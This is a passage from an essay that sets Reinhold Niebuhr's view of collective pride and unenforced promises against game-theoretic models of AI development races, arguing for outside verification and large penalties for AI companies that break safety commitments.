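By this standard, most promises AI companies made in 2026 were weak. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, did not depend on a rival's signature, and no rival or regulator had agreed to penalise the company for abandoning it.

The model may be too optimistic about AI because its players learn from many races, whereas a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to learn. The threat that keeps developers signing is also dangerous, since one developer's refusal to sign can make the others reckless. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) still leaves it to future research to determine which regulatory arrangements would best align companies' goals with public safety.

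Niebuhr also put little faith in promises without enforcement. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, he considered agreements like the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war, unrealistic. In 1932, as Japan was conquering Manchuria, he correctly predicted that the League of Nations would fail to prevent war. He believed workers would get fair wages only by organising and striking, and that relations between groups would always be "predominantly political rather than ethical". He thought moral appeals had some effect, but that groups yielded at least as much to the other side's power.

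Niebuhr's account conflicts with Han and colleagues' model over whether developers should be free to refuse an agreement. In the model, a cheat knows that it is cheating, and a developer that stays out does so because it benefits from taking risks. Niebuhr would expect some developers to stay out because they had convinced themselves that the danger was lower than it was. A company that estimated a 50 percent risk at 30 percent could decline to sign and sincerely regard itself as an honest innovator. His account therefore favours compulsory rules where the danger is serious, even if they sometimes prevent a risk worth taking.

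### Whether a diagnosis of pride is any use

None of these remedies requires anyone to become less proud, so talking about pride may add little. Waltz complained that nobody can remove sin. The philosopher Sidney Hook raised a related objection in *New Failure of Nerve* (1943), writing that for Niebuhr "the tincture of sin is present" whether people are selfish or righteous. If pride taints every choice, knowing this does not help anyone decide what to do.

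The objection holds against a plan to cure pride, but it is weaker against using the diagnosis of pride to decide who should judge a company's safeguards. Suppose a reliable agreement removed all the competitive pressure on AI companies. Someone who thought that pressure was the whole problem might then let each company decide when its own safeguards were good enough, while someone who expected self-deception would still give the decision to an outsider.

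Diagnosing collective egoism could also do harm, because a government whose fears are dismissed as pride is unlikely to become more trusting. In the precipice model, with two teams, μ = 1 and no information about capability, if the accusation raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.6, the chance of disaster would rise from 0 to 17 percent.

Niebuhr held that the diagnosis applies first to one's own side. He opposed Communism, but he aimed much of his criticism at the United States and urged its leaders to be cautious in the Cold War. In *The Irony of American History* (1952), he observed that a country whose founders hoped it would be an "innocent nation" had ended up in a power struggle in which innocence was impossible. He also questioned himself, writing in 1928 that he had always thought himself "a fairly brutal realist" but was beginning to suspect that this was a pose.

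When applied this way, the diagnosis can change what a group does. In the example of the rival's data centre, a developer that took into account the fear it caused had reason to hold back, and it could conclude this without accusing anyone.

Niebuhr thought nations were incapable of this kind of self-criticism, so he seems to be asking groups to do something he said they could not. The best reply is that individuals can do it, and that rules can protect them when they do, for instance by letting employees take their concerns to outside evaluators. But even a self-critical leader may have little room to act. Niebuhr pointed out that a person can choose to give up an advantage, but a statesman has to answer to citizens who may not want to. He thought this constrained democratic leaders the most.

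### Building trust

In a trust game, building trust means making each side more confident that the other will hold back, while in the precipice model it means reducing enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology as one way to reduce enmity, but this could backfire when capabilities are public, because it also helps the runner-up catch up. Suppose the leader is 0.4 ahead and enmity is 0.5, which gives a safety level of 0.8. If sharing halves the lead and enmity stays the same, safety falls to 0.4. To keep safety from falling, sharing would have to reduce enmity by at least the same proportion as the lead.

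Niebuhr preferred diplomacy and economic aid to military force, but he did not expect goodwill between nations to outlast their interest in it. He cited Britain's condemnation of Belgian atrocities in the Congo before the First World War. He thought the condemnation was right but was meant to put pressure on Belgium. On this view, an agreement to share the profits from AI could be useful while the profits lasted, but the parties would still need some way to hold one another to it.

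### Limits that outsiders verify

Both accounts support limits that outsiders can verify and penalties set by someone other than the competitors. In the incentive models, verification lets each side hold back without fear of falling behind, and penalties make racing a worse choice. Niebuhr would value both measures for the same reasons, and also because groups judge their own conduct poorly.

This extra reason affects how large a penalty should be. In the prisoner's dilemma with a 5 percent chance of disaster, a fine above 95 would deter a clear-sighted developer that was certain to pay it. A developer that had persuaded itself that the regulator would excuse it half the time would need a fine above 190. Niebuhr's account is therefore a reason to set fines well above the level that would deter a clear-sighted developer, and to write rules that leave companies little room to argue for their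 own exemption.

The two accounts could also disagree about when to relax the limits. The precipice model predicts that a company would take more precautions if it moved far ahead, so a regulator who relied on the model might watch that company less closely. Niebuhr would want the regulator to watch it more closely, because its power had grown and its rivals could no longer check it.

In the model of Han and colleagues, the institution that punishes cheats has no interests of its own. A government can play a similar role among its own companies, though Niebuhr would want courts and voters to check the government too. No outsider has enough power to punish the United States or China, so each would have to inspect the other and be ready to resume development if it found a breach. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a renewed race can sustain pacing between self-interested firms, and they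 think their results might apply to the two countries. This is close to what Niebuhr meant by balancing force with force. But he saw no "sharp line" between defensive and aggressive attitudes, so the two governments would be wise to agree on what counts as a breach before either accuses the other of one.
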